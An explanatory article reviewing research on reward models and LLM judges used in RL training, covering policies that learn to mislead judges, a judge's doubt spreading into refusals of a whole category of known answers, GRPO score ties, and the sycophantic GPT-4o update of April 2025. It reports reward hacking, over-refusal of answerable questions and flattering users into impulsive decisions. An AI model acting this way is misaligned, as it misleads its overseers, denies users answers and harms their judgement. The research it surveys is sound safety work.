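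The responses also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses in the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. Policies built on the other two base models scored lower on the benchmark.

A likely explanation is that a small judge trained on the large gold judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so outputs that fool the small judge fool the gold judge too. A non-reasoning judge probably has more weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, and exploiting those lowers the gold score. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but found that imitating the gold judge's reasoning was essential to the high scores.

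Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their laws might break down once policies could manipulate the scorer, though they thought their own models were too weak to do so. In these runs, the gold score never began to fall, so someone looking only at the curve would have thought training had worked. The same doubt applies to any experiment that uses a model as the standard of quality, unless people also read the responses.

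### What a policy inherits from its judge

Policies can also go wrong without exploiting anything. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs that taught models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The main policies were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the policy was right more than half the time.

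The scorers included an answer key, five prompted judges of roughly the policies' size, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The smaller judges gave a probability that each answer was correct. When a probability of 50% was enough for acceptance, one of these judges accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones. The policies trained against it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also ran stricter versions, in which a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

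Very little of the information in a scorer's judgements of individual answers carried over to new questions. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question but rarely made related mistakes elsewhere. Even training against the answer key or Sonnet corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. The policies mostly learned to recognise their own uncertainty. The untrained model could already do this if it answered each question 32 times and abstained when its answers disagreed.

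The judge's doubts about a whole category of questions carried over very well to the model trained against it. At the strictest setting, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted an answer only at a probability above 98%. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

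To check the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections, changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers and trained the policies again.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals refused, Llama | Known capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The refusals in the first row come from the scorer's general strictness, since it still rejected many other answers. Rejecting four more answers was then enough to make Llama stop answering most of a category. With a more lenient version of the scorer, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting the 12 answers raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

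The policies could still name the capitals. With the phrase "I don't know" blocked, Llama answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while the policy trained with that judge had refusal rates of 89% and 5%.

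Policies trained with strict judges refused about as many known answers overall as policies trained with random rejections, so neither accuracy nor the refusal rate revealed the lost category. A majority vote of five judges didn't help because they shared the same doubt. Sonnet caused no such loss at its normal threshold. Rewarding a policy for agreeing with the majority of its own answers from before training caused little loss, with refusals at 9% for Qwen and 11% for Llama.

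The experiments covered only short factual answers. In one test on a different task, where the policy had to decide which requests to refuse, the judges' rejections didn't cluster in categories, so it's unclear how common the problem is in open-ended writing. Signals other than a prompted judge can also cause it. On one dataset, the answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers because they were worded differently, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to every question. A reward model with similar false rejections would probably do similar harm, but Yue and Vance didn't train one.

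### When every response gets the same score

A signal can also fail by not separating responses at all. GRPO converts each score in a group into an advantage, which determines how far training raises or lowers that response's probability:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If every response in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group's preference signal has no effect on the policy. For a prompt with eight responses, this wastes eight generations and eight judgements.

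Partial ties also waste information. Suppose six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the advantages are about 0.47, −0.28 and −2.56. Training moves the policy away from the worst response but reinforces the six tied responses equally, even if one of them is much better than the rest.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how often different ways of prompting a judge lead to ties. The judge scores each response against a rubric, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. With four equally weighted criteria, ratings allow 41 different totals, while true-or-false marks allow only five, so any set of eight responses marked that way must include ties.

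The researchers trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of completely tied groups in seven. Policies trained on ratings had the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons. Almost all of this advantage came from the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, with which they scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, they scored higher in only three of eight.

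Yet GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when it gave ratings instead of true-or-false marks, agreeing less with a panel of stronger models in all four settings. The finer scores seem to have helped training more than the lost accuracy hurt it. Most of the gains were small, though. One of the largest was on ResearchQA, a science benchmark, where the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589. The grader was gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to mislead.

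Having the judge give its verdict before its written critique led to the best average score in 12 of 16 settings, although it didn't consistently reduce ties. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a mistaken critique first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict.

Breaking ties helps only if the new score differences reflect real differences in quality. Because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation, a tiny difference can produce as large an advantage as a big one. If seven responses score 7.00 and the eighth scores 7.01, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, exactly as it would if it had scored 9. A scalar reward model almost never gives two different responses identical scores, so it avoids groups in which every score is tied, but it can turn meaningless differences into large updates. A judge that gives whole-number scores often produces ties. Weighting each possible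 score by its probability, as Lee and colleagues did, produces finer scores, but dividing by the standard deviation can then amplify the noise in them.

Ties may also make a learned refusal hard to undo. Once a policy answers "I don't know" in all eight samples, each earns 0.5 and the group has no effect on training. A correct answer would earn more if the judge accepted it, but the policy no longer produces any.

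### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a deployed product involved human ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

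The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, but each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

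Gao and colleagues had said that their experiments couldn't capture this kind of failure, because their gold model both supplied the labels and graded the result, which made the labels correct by definition. In practice, a person can give a high rating to an answer that feels good at the time and be worse off for following it. A reward model that predicted thumbs-up ratings perfectly would also score such answers highly, and so would a judge prompted to predict those ratings.

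### How the two sources compare

Reward models and LLM judges can both reward the wrong things, but the evidence suggests that their weaknesses differ somewhat. Reward models fail most clearly by becoming stale. Larger models and more labels delay this, and fresh labels can correct it. A reasoning judge may resist simple exploits for longer, but a policy can learn to mislead it, and other judges can also score the resulting outputs highly. Prompted judges also give coarse scores, and a strict judge can pass on its doubt about a whole category to the policy.

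These differences may be due more to how the experiments were designed than to the signals. Gao and colleagues tested only scalar reward models, on GPT-3-era policies. Yue and Vance, and Zhang and colleagues, tested prompted judges on other tasks, without a reward model for comparison. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned nearly all their judges on the gold judge's scores, which makes them closer to generative reward models than to prompted judges. Their one run with an unmodified Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge raised the policies' gold-judge scores only slightly, although the scores Qwen gave rose quickly.

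None of these studies trains the same policy on the same prompts against a scalar reward model and a prompted judge of similar cost, continuing until performance has peaked and begun to fall in both runs. Such a study would need human raters to grade the policies at several points during training, because a gold model could mistakenly give bad responses high scores. It would also need to compare win rates at matched KL divergence. Best-of-n results couldn't replace the training runs, since Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts best-of-n results far better than PPO results.

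Lee and colleagues came closest to testing which signal fails first when they compared a judge's direct scores with a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. But raters saw only the finished policies, so the result can't show what would have happened if training had continued.
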